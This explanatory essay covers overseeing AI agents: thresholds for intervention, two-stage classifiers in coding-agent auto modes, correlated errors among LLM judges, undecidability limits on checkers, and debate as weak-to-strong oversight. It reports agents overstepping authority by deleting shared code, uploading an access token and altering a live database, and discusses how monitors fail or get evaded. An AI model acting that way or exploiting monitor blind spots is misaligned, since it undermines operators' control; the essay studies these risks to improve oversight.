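An overseer that estimates the probability of a violation needs a threshold above which it intervenes. Let p be that probability, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Stopping the action is cheaper on average if:

```
p × M > (1 − p) × F,   which means   p > F / (F + M)
```

Suppose that stopping lawful pumping for a day costs the farm $2,000, and allowing unlawful pumping costs the neighbours $18,000. The threshold for intervening is then 10%, so a 30% chance of a violation is enough to justify stopping the pumps. If a heatwave raises the cost of a lost day's watering to $18,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and the overseer should let the pumping continue at the same 30% chance.

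The probability must account for how rare violations are. In the example above, a flag from the overseer means only a 9% chance of a violation. With a threshold of 10%, ignoring such a flag would minimise expected loss, even though the overseer catches 95% of violations.

False alarms can also be dangerous in themselves. Etzioni and Etzioni mention complaints that automatic emergency brakes stopped cars so suddenly that they endangered other traffic. On an empty street, a car can safely brake for something that is probably a plastic bag. With a lorry close behind it at 100 km/h, it should require stronger evidence that the object is a child before braking. A car with one fixed threshold would brake too often on the motorway or not often enough in the street. Drivers who have had too many false alarms may also switch off automatic braking where they can, losing its protection in real emergencies.

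When the overseer is unsure, it can abstain and refer the case to a person. Suppose the owner's time and the delay cost $200, and she always reaches the right answer. With the original costs, the overseer should allow the pumping if the chance of a violation is below about 1%, stop it above 90%, and refer everything in between. That range is wide because $200 is small compared with the cost of either mistake. It narrows if the owner makes mistakes, and if she approves whatever she sees, asking her only adds $200 to the cost of allowing the action.

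*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a method called Trust or Escalate, which uses a model's confidence to decide which cases go to people and offers provable guarantees. Referring a case also requires a safe way to wait for the answer. The farm can keep pumping its usual 300 cubic metres until the owner answers, but there is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to hit something.

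### Thresholds in use

Developers already face these trade-offs. In 2026 they increasingly used AI systems to monitor agents' actions, after incidents in which agents had exceeded their authority. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one in which an agent tried to change a live database. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which classifiers approve or block actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. In August the company made auto mode the default for several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

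The overseer in auto mode has two stages, and the second re-examines what the first has flagged. gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's error rates for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real cases of agents overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

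The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more violations through. The rates for real actions imply about 81,000 fewer false alarms and 104 more misses in the earlier example of a million actions with 1,000 violations. Anthropic's choice therefore makes sense if a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. That tradeoff may be reasonable when a false alarm interrupts a programmer and a missed action deletes a file that has a backup, but it would be hard to defend if a missed action could wipe out a hospital's records. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

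Error rates also depend on the cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 forbidden actions (19%) and 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). In those cases, knowing that it had blocked an action told you practically nothing about whether the action was allowed.

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents too, mostly after they have acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months its system examined tens of millions of work sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. Human reviewers can manage about seven alerts a day, but a false alarm rate of even 1% would have overwhelmed them. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, although this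 comparison can't reveal cases that both missed. OpenAI published these figures before the incidents of summer 2026, so they are weak evidence about how such a monitor handles more serious misbehaviour.

### Why a second judge may add little

One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second overseer and stop an action only if both flag it. Suppose the second overseer has the same error rates as the farm's current one. The benefit then depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same actions. In the table, the correlation between their errors applies separately to violations and to permissible actions.

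| Correlation between their errors | Violations caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 926 | 5,045 | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

Independent overseers would eliminate almost all the false alarms, but moderately correlated ones would leave about half of them. Correlation also limits the benefit if the builder wants fewer misses and stops any action that either overseer flags. Independent overseers would then miss about 3 of the 1,000 violations, compared with about 26 for overseers with a correlation of 0.5.

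To measure how alike models are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

```
CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

CAPA subtracts chance agreement because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent judges would.

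For questions with more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives two options 80% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

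These results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers say they can't establish what causes the pattern. But the judges' errors probably arise because, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. If the irrigation agent wrongly believes that a drained clay layer will refill, an overseer with the same belief will approve the pumping.

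Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

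```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)
```

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 have an effective number of about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because frontier models shared about as many errors across companies as Google's models did with one another. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three frontier judges, because the small models were much less accurate. On a set of safety questions, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

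Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, though not always with the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and clearly better on two others. "Wrong" here means different from most of the human annotators, who themselves disagreed about many pairs, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

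Even judges built in different ways can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that passing cases from one kind to the other improved results only slightly. A builder should therefore choose a second overseer by testing both on the same cases and counting the errors they share. A simple program that reads the farm's water meter may add more than another language model, because a misleading description of the plan wouldn't affect its reading.

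### Who sets the overseer's norms and who may override it

Someone has to decide what the overseer enforces. In R Street Institute's *Experts*, an article about AI in medical care, Amitai Etzioni says "the legislature decides", because laws already cover most of the behaviour that people care about. This is reasonable for the norms, but legislatures rarely say how sure an overseer must be before it acts. The farm's owner has good reason to set that threshold too high, because false alarms about pumping harm her while misses harm her neighbours. It would be better for the water authority to set the threshold for legal norms, and for the owner to set it for her own instruction to keep the farm healthy.

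The same division helps decide who can override a verdict. The owner should be able to overrule a verdict that rests only on her instruction, since she can change the instruction. If a verdict rests on a drought order, letting her overrule it would defeat the order, so she should have to ask the authority.

Etzioni and Etzioni discuss overrides mainly for cars. Passengers may want to stop and help people trapped in a burning car, or to speed to a hospital. Opponents of overrides worry about drunk or angry drivers, and about cars that need to coordinate their movements. The Etzionis reply that free societies usually let people control their own tools and punish abuse afterwards. As a compromise, they suggest letting passengers override the car at will, but having it pull over and stop if they then behave dangerously. This returns the difficult judgement to the car, which would have to tell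 a rush to hospital from reckless driving.

The Etzionis' final safeguard is an off-switch that lets people shut down both the operational system and its overseer. They add in a footnote that anyone who drives the car remains subject to its monitoring program and can escape it only by not using the car. People can therefore stop the machine, but they can't always make it do what the overseer forbids. The Etzionis admit that they have no new answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

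Caleb Watney, then a technology policy associate at the R Street Institute, suggests publishing the guardians' code so that "everyone watches the watcher". Outsiders could then find errors that the builder missed or hid. But a learned model is hard to interpret even when it is public, and anyone with a copy can search for harmful plans that it will approve.

### What the overseer should record

People can check an overseer's decisions only if it keeps a record of them. For each action, the record should include the proposal, the facts the overseer relied on, the version of the law it applied, its estimate, its threshold and its verdict. It should also name anyone who overrode the verdict and give their reason. The overseer has to collect this information while the agent works, because nobody can tell from the finished result that the agent skipped a consent check. The agent must not be able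 to edit the record.

Auditors who review only flagged actions will find false alarms but no misses, so they need to examine allowed actions too. This is hard when violations are rare. In the example of a million actions, the overseer allowed 989,060, including 50 violations. An auditor who checked 10,000 of these at random would find no violations about 60% of the time. Planting violations is more efficient, although an overseer that recognises the tests may handle them differently from real cases.

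### Keeping people in charge at speed

The Etzionis wanted people to have the final say, but they also argued that people can't keep up with machines. Hyrax cites figures from Anthropic that show the difficulty. Human testers who had to approve an agent's commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

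Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, so independent tests would be useful. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because people missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. A command may look harmless unless the reader knows which files it affects, and people often don't check.

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of requests for permission. This isn't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single steps. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, though that is also a way of exercising control.

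The farm's owner could use her attention similarly by approving a plan for the season, with a pumping limit for each well, and letting the overseer check every change in pumping against it. The overseer would refer a proposal to her only if it fell outside the plan or if the water level dropped faster than expected. She would still have the off-switch but would need a safe way to use it, because shutting down the whole irrigation system in a heatwave could kill the orchard.

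## Whether full oversight requires general intelligence

An overseer that only compares pumping with a plan the owner has approved can be a fairly simple program. The generality claim is that full oversight, which has no such limits, would require general intelligence.

### What makes a problem AI-complete

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Similarly, a full solution to any AI-complete problem would solve all the others. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, described such problems as "just too hard". According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, people still use the term mostly to convey how difficult a problem is.

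Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), tried to make the idea precise. He imagined a "human oracle" that can solve any problem that at least one human mind can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. The human oracle can solve it.
2. A program can quickly convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. ("Quickly" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.)

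Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, meets both conditions because the examiner can ask about anything. Chess fails because a starting position holds too little information to encode a question such as how to remove an appendix.

He also wanted to test four areas that an encyclopedia edited by Stuart Shapiro described as AI-complete in 1992: understanding language, solving problems, reasoning with stored knowledge and interpreting images. According to the encyclopedia, understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro defines human-level intelligent behaviour as behaviour that people commonly regard as intelligent when a person does it. Judging a lawsuit meets this definition, but so does playing chess, which machines can do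 superbly without being able to do much else.

A proof that full oversight is AI-complete would have to show how to turn any problem into a question for the overseer, so that the verdict reveals the solution. Showing that a generally intelligent system could do the overseer's job isn't enough, because such a system could also play chess, which doesn't require general intelligence.

An overseer gives only yes-or-no verdicts, but these can be combined into a longer answer. Seven yes-or-no questions can identify one of 128 possible characters, so 7,000 verdicts can spell out a 1,000-character answer, as long as all the questions concern the same answer.

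### Turning any question into a legal question

Courts decide whether a surgeon was negligent, whether an invention was new when its inventor applied for a patent, and whether a bridge was sound. An overseer that judged all these cases correctly would have to know surgery, engineering and the history of technology.

Contracts make the argument more general. A seller can guarantee any factual statement, such as "this alloy melts below 900°C", and promise to pay the buyer $100 if it is false. Whether the seller owes $100 is then a legal question, and the answer reveals whether the statement is true. Writing the contract takes barely longer than writing the statement. A system that judged every legal question correctly could therefore answer nearly any factual question.

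This satisfies Yampolskiy's second condition but probably not his first, since no person can answer every such question. He calls a problem "AI-hard" if it is at least as hard as the AI-complete ones, whether or not people can solve it. Perfect legal judgement would be AI-hard, so it might require more than human-level general intelligence.

However, courts don't have perfect legal judgement, and they have procedures for deciding a case when nobody knows the answer. Suppose the seller guarantees that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. A court wouldn't try to settle the question. It would ask the buyer to prove that the guarantee was false, and the buyer would lose.

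Courts use similar methods for surgery, patents and bridges. In England, a surgeon is generally not negligent if a responsible body of surgeons would support what she did and their opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. American courts presume that a granted patent is valid unless a challenger proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. In a case about a bridge, a judge hears from engineers and may ask whether the design met the published code.

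An overseer could likewise consult a groundwater model, require the irrigation agent to show that extra pumping is lawful, and default to the usual 300 cubic metres a day if the agent fails to do so. The contract argument is then no longer persuasive, because the overseer can reach the verdict the law prescribes without finding out whether the underlying statement is true.

The reply has limits, though. A court and its expert witnesses together have a great deal of general intelligence, even if no single person among them knows both surgery and law. An overseer would still need to notice that a case calls for a hydrologist, and to decide which hydrologist to believe when two disagree. It would also lack the help a judge gets from opposing lawyers, who look for flaws in each other's evidence, unless its builders add a system to argue the neighbours' side. Burdens of proof only determine who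 suffers from mistakes and don't remove them, so if the agent has to prove that its pumping is harmless, the farm will lose some water it could have pumped without harm.

### Ashby's nine requisites

Listing an overseer's parts is another way to estimate how much intelligence it needs. Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* gives nine requirements for a regulator, meaning anything that controls a system, to be both effective and ethical. The table applies them to two versions of the farm's water law.

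| Requisite | Enforcing a yearly cap | Enforcing "reasonable use" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: goals in a clear order | Keep pumping under the cap | Balance the farm's needs and the neighbours' |
| Truth about the past and present | A reliable water meter | Facts about the crops, wells and aquifer too |
| Variety of possible actions | Close the valve | Reduce, delay or refer the pumping too |
| Predictability of effects | Estimate when pumping will reach the cap | Forecast water levels for decades |
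| Intelligence to choose an action | Compare two numbers | Weigh evidence, harms and precedents |
| Influence on the system | Control of the valve | Control of the valve |
| Ethics: rules in a clear order | The cap | Rules that someone must first derive from the standard |
| Integrity of all parts | A meter and valve that resist tampering | Protection from misleading plans too |
| Transparency | A log of readings | A log of evidence and reasons too |

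The first six requisites make a regulator effective, and Ashby adds ethics, integrity and transparency for a regulator that must also be ethical. He expresses effectiveness as the product of the first six, each scored between 0 and 1. Six scores of 0.9 give only 0.53, and a single score near zero brings the product close to zero. He doesn't think anyone can measure these scores meaningfully, but the formula shows that intelligence can't make up for a lack of the other requisites.

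Ashby discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that lowered the aircraft's nose if it appeared to be climbing too steeply. On the basic model, the system relied on a single sensor. In October 2018, the sensor failed on one flight, the system forced the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash killed 157 people less than five months later. Checking the reading against another sensor would probably have helped more than a better method for choosing a response.

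Ashby's list of nine requisites is closer to a useful checklist than to a theorem. He argues that each one is necessary by asking whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and he thinks the answers are obvious. He concedes that he can't prove the nine are sufficient, and says he would add a tenth if someone found one.

For predictability, he relies on an actual theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". This makes it sound as if an overseer protecting society would need a model of society in its memory. The mathematics requires much less. Conant and Ashby considered regulators that keep outcomes as predictable as possible, and showed that the simplest of them always respond to the same state in the same way:

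```
R = h(S)
```

Here S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and h is a fixed rule linking them. In the theorem, "model" means only this rule. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C has such a rule, although it does not predict anything or understand houses.

The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that full oversight requires general intelligence. Mick Ashby also requires that the regulator be able to rank actions by their future effects, which is more demanding than the theorem, at least for "reasonable use". But he defines intelligence as the ability to make an informed selection, and says he does not equate it with human intelligence. How much intelligence an overseer needs depends on what it regulates and on how many hard decisions lawmakers have already made.

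### No perfect checker

Some writers have used the theory of computation to argue that no overseer could be perfect, however intelligent. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a hypothetical engineer with a criminal past who delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. There is always a right choice, and the robot has all the information that determines it, but no program can make the right choice for every possible piece of software.

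Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, give a short proof of a similar result. Adapted to the farm, it starts with an irrigation agent built from any program T and any input I:

```
agent(T, I):
    run T on I
    pump more water than the law allows
```

Running T is a harmless internal calculation. The agent reaches the second step only if T finishes, so it breaks the law if and only if T finishes. A perfect checker, which always answers and is always right about every agent, could therefore be used to determine whether any given program will finish.

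Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will finish. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would finish, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. If we give D its own text, D runs forever when H predicts that it will finish, and finishes when H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so neither H nor the perfect checker can exist.

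Rice's theorem extends this to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to show that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on it. Alfonseca and colleagues add that the theorem rules out a general method for recognising whether a machine is superintelligent.

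These results don't support the generality claim. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so the results limit generally intelligent systems just as much. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers an AI model that suggests possible violations, paired with a program that tests them. A better model finds more violations in the same time, but the pair will still report finding no violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. If full oversight means never being wrong about any program, general intelligence isn't enough for it.

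Englert and colleagues don't say whether people face the same limit, since that depends on whether human minds can do something that computers can't. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a stronger claim about machines. It argues that a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all scenarios, and that the halting problem (the problem of telling whether a program will finish) prevents anyone from being certain that an artificial agent will do so. This standard seems too strict, because nobody can be certain that a human judge would reach a decision in every case either, and we don't conclude that judges can't be moral.

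In practice, the problem is rare unless someone creates it deliberately. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested 2.2 million small random programs, of which about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every violation he had been able to identify. He then wrote programs that obtained a checker's verdict on themselves and then did the opposite. Every checker that used less than the full time allowed was wrong about the program written against it.

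Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is rarely feasible. Even a program with 300 bits of memory, too little to store a short sentence, can have about 10⁹⁰ states, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Judging actions or demanding proof

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by judging single actions instead of predicting whether the irrigation agent will ever break the law. The agent can run T for any length of time, and if it then requests too much water, the overseer keeps the valve closed.

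How well this works depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle compares three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm compliance in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Never let a secret affect what the program publishes | No | No |

If a program hasn't answered a request, it may still answer tomorrow, so no amount of waiting proves a violation. Lawmakers can fix this by adding a deadline. If the law requires an agent to report its water use within a day, the overseer knows after a day whether the agent has complied. Checking that a program keeps a secret is harder, because the overseer would have to compare what the program publishes when it is given different secrets, and a run that has stopped publishing may only be slow.

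An overseer that judges single actions may also miss harm that builds up over many of them, as when ten farms each receive permission to pump a little more. And a single action can contain a whole program, as when the agent asks to install new software on the pumps. The overseer must then predict what that program will do, which brings back the original problem.

For such cases, it can reject any program that lacks a proof of safety. The Linux operating system uses a verifier like this for small programs that run in its core. This approach also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that no reliable checker can avoid this, using the example of a program that searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and misbehaves only if it finds one. A reliable checker can never certify this program, so the program never misbehaves, yet the checker has to reject it. In his tests on tiny machines,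 a rule that accepted only machines with no forbidden operation let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of AI systems supply a proof that a computer can check, so that the overseer only has to verify the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Melo and colleagues want developers to build systems from parts already proven to be aligned, and to guarantee that the systems stop after finitely many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that methods limited to restricted programs could cope with a superintelligent machine working on problems such as epidemics or poverty. Even for simpler systems, Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere, for example to a water meter that the agent can bypass.

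### Narrow and unrestricted overseers

The chess example suggests a test for whether an overseer is narrow enough to avoid the generality claim. If nobody can turn an arbitrary question into an input for it, the reduction to general intelligence fails. An overseer for speed limits passes this test because it receives only speeds, places and times, which can't express a question about surgery.

Most tax work is arithmetic, but some of it requires judgement about other subjects. Britain gives tax relief for research and development only if the work is meant to advance science or technology. An overseer checking these claims would have to judge whether a new battery design, for example, was an advance or a routine improvement. In 1991, a British tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes or biscuits, because chocolate-covered biscuits were taxable and cakes were not. It decided they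 were cakes, taking into account that they go hard when stale, like cakes, while biscuits go soft.

A website's content policy can be very short, but the posts it covers can be about anything. To enforce a ban on false medical claims, an overseer has to be able to judge any medical claim that users post. If a post claims that a certain drug prevents strokes, the overseer has to know whether it does.

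How narrow an overseer is therefore depends on what it has to decide from its inputs, and its field is a poor guide to that. Builders can make the task narrower by having people make the difficult judgements first. Tax software works largely because an accountant has already classified each payment. Similarly, a content overseer could flag only claims that a health authority has already listed as false, and send the rest to a moderator.

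An unrestricted overseer would have to handle novel domains, which is difficult for a collection of narrow overseers like the modules Ashby would give a robot, one for each body of law. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, define artificial general intelligence as performing at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, "including novel ones". Suppose the irrigation agent offers to pay a neighbour to leave a field unplanted so that the farm can use his water. The water-law overseer finds that pumping stays under the cap, and the contract overseer finds that the agreement is valid. Neither accounts for the subsidy the neighbour receives for planting that field. The builder could make the collection refuse every unfamiliar plan, but then it would also refuse many good ones.

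### From understanding to reliability

General-purpose language models have made this breadth much easier to obtain. In 2026, a builder doesn't need a separate module for crop subsidies, because a model that can read a water statute can also read the rules on subsidies. The same model can answer some questions about hydrology, surgery and bridges, and can give a verdict on almost any action described to it, so an unrestricted overseer of modest quality is already possible.

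The claim that full oversight requires general intelligence may be partly true, since builders do get the necessary breadth from general-purpose models. But it is no longer a good reason to think that useful overseers are far away. Whether these models have general intelligence depends on the definition. Yampolskiy's human oracle matches the best human mind on every problem, which is a much higher standard than matching one ordinary person.

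People often called machine translation AI-complete, and translating every text as well as an expert might require general intelligence. Yet translation programs became useful to millions of people long before they could do that, because most texts don't require an expert's skill. Oversight may develop in the same way, but its failures matter more, because an agent looking for extra water may search for exactly the plans that its overseer misjudges.

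The experiments on agents suggest that much, but not all, of the remaining difficulty is reliability. In Copyright-Bench, a simple reminder prevented many violations, so the models evidently understood copyright fairly well but often failed to apply it unless reminded. In EU-Agent-Bench, quoting the law to Gemini hardly helped, which may point to a lack of understanding. Nobody can yet test whether models understand long-run effects on society well enough.

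An overseer may also need to be far more reliable than its builders can demonstrate. Suppose the irrigation agent takes 200 actions a day over a season of 100 days. To have a 95% chance of judging them all correctly, the overseer could make no more than about one error in 390,000 verdicts, assuming errors are independent. To show with 95% confidence that it was this reliable, its builders would need about 1.2 million representative test cases without an error.

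General intelligence doesn't guarantee reliability on this scale. The people who tested Anthropic's coding agent had general intelligence, yet they missed most of the dangerous commands. An AI overseer won't get tired, but it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case.

### As hard as alignment

Some writers on AI safety think the problem is as hard as alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) but easier than general intelligence. They see the difficulty as translating rules that people understand into a form a machine can apply without losing what those people intended. A computer can follow a program exactly and still surprise the programmer, because the instructions she wrote didn't match what she wanted. In the same way, an overseer could follow its specification exactly and still let the aquifer run dry.

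Human values make the translation harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that moral philosophy has found no satisfactory way to formalise them. Better knowledge of language doesn't remove the problem, since lawyers who understand English well still argue about what "reasonable" means.

Critics of this view reply that understanding natural language is part of general intelligence, so the translation can't be harder than building a generally intelligent system. They add that machines can follow orders without having values, and that simple safeguards often work. For example, exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too far. But people designed those safeguards after learning how markets fail. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and other firms could learn from the mistake. If an overseer's first serious mistake permanently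 compacts the clay in an aquifer, learning from it won't restore the water to the farms above.

The comparison with alignment also holds up fairly well, in the sense that a solution to either problem could be used to solve much of the other. If builders had a perfect overseer, they could attach it to any agent and block every action that people wouldn't want. This would solve the part of alignment that concerns preventing harm, although the agent might then do nothing useful. Conversely, an AI system that was both aligned and sufficiently capable could do the overseer's job. Capability is necessary but not sufficient, since the models of 2026 have a lot of it and people still can't trust them to judge every action. However, an overseer that only compares a water meter reading with a yearly cap needs neither general intelligence nor a solution to alignment, as long as the agent can't tamper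 with the meter.

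## Whether a weaker system can oversee a stronger one

Etzioni and Etzioni use a household circuit breaker as an example of a simple guardian that the system it protects can't outwit. An overseer that only compares a meter reading with a cap works in much the same way. The Etzionis still expect guardians to become smarter as operational systems improve. Since human intelligence is unlikely to keep pace, they think people may have little choice but to use AI to check AI.

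A circuit breaker doesn't need to be smarter to guard against a computerised oven than against a toaster. Either appliance can overload the wires only by drawing too much current. Neither can alter what the breaker measures or look for another way to overload the wires. Cutting the power is also usually safe. The comparison holds for the farm if the law sets a cap, the agent can't tamper with the meter, and closing the valve does little harm.

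Even in a house, a circuit breaker isn't enough to keep people safe. A current of a tenth of an amp can kill a person, but a 16-amp breaker will let it flow. Electricians therefore also install a device that compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back, and cuts the power if about 0.03 amps goes missing. Before anyone could build that device, somebody had to discover the danger and find something to measure that would reveal it.

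No single quantity measures whether an action is legal, and nobody has a complete list of quantities that together would. The farm could have separate limits for the pumping rate, the water level and the salt in the soil. An agent that leased a well next door and pumped from there might stay within all of them and still break the law.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a more flexible way to combine weak checks, with formal safety guarantees. It adds up how far an action would move several oversight signals from where a baseline action would leave them:

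```
penalty = Σᵢ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline)|
```

Each qᵢ is one signal, such as a smaller model's rating of the action. The formula resembles the impact measures described earlier and has a similar weakness, because harm that changes none of the signals adds nothing to the penalty.

Where a simple test exists, a more capable overseer may not be better. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors and found no clear relation between their capability and how far they fell short, while a very simple program did better than all of them.

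### When checking is easier than producing

For more complicated tasks, a weaker overseer's best hope is that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but if she writes out every step formally, a computer can check it in minutes. An accountant has to know which of many tax reliefs might apply to a client, while an inspector needs to look up only those claimed on the return.

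Language models show some of this advantage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave models difficult programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger models solved 60 to 74% of them and judged whether an answer was correct with 76 to 91% accuracy. The improvement is smaller than it may seem, because a model that approved all its own answers would already be right about as often as it solved the problems.

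Checking is harder when the answer omits something. A tax return can be correct on every line and still leave out the rent from a flat, which an inspector would discover only by looking elsewhere, perhaps at property records. The irrigation agent could likewise give accurate readings for four wells and omit a fifth. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that very capable agents might avoid overt violations while committing covert ones that people can't readily detect.

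Vague standards remove much of the advantage too. An overseer can multiply 83 by 97, but it has no similar calculation for checking whether pumping is "reasonable". It has to itself weigh the farm's needs against the neighbours', which is most of the work the agent should have done.

Long delays cause a different problem, because the overseer can't wait to see whether a plan works. If the agent claims that its plan will leave enough water in twenty years, the overseer can check the arithmetic and the rainfall records. Otherwise it needs its own forecast, which means doing nearly the same job as the agent with less ability.

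### Debate between models

Research on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors is called "scalable oversight". One of its best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. On the farm, a second model would argue the neighbours' side and would have a reason to mention the fifth well if it knew about it.

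Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which a strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge gives a verdict. They compared it with "consultancy", where the judge hears only from the proposer, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored the judges by averaging their F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

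In the pairs that benefited, judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In a sample of correct verdicts from one weaker judge, gpt-oss-20b, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder can test both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so debate may also take less computation than it sounds.

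People may make better use of debates than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy didn't improve when they heard from only one adviser.

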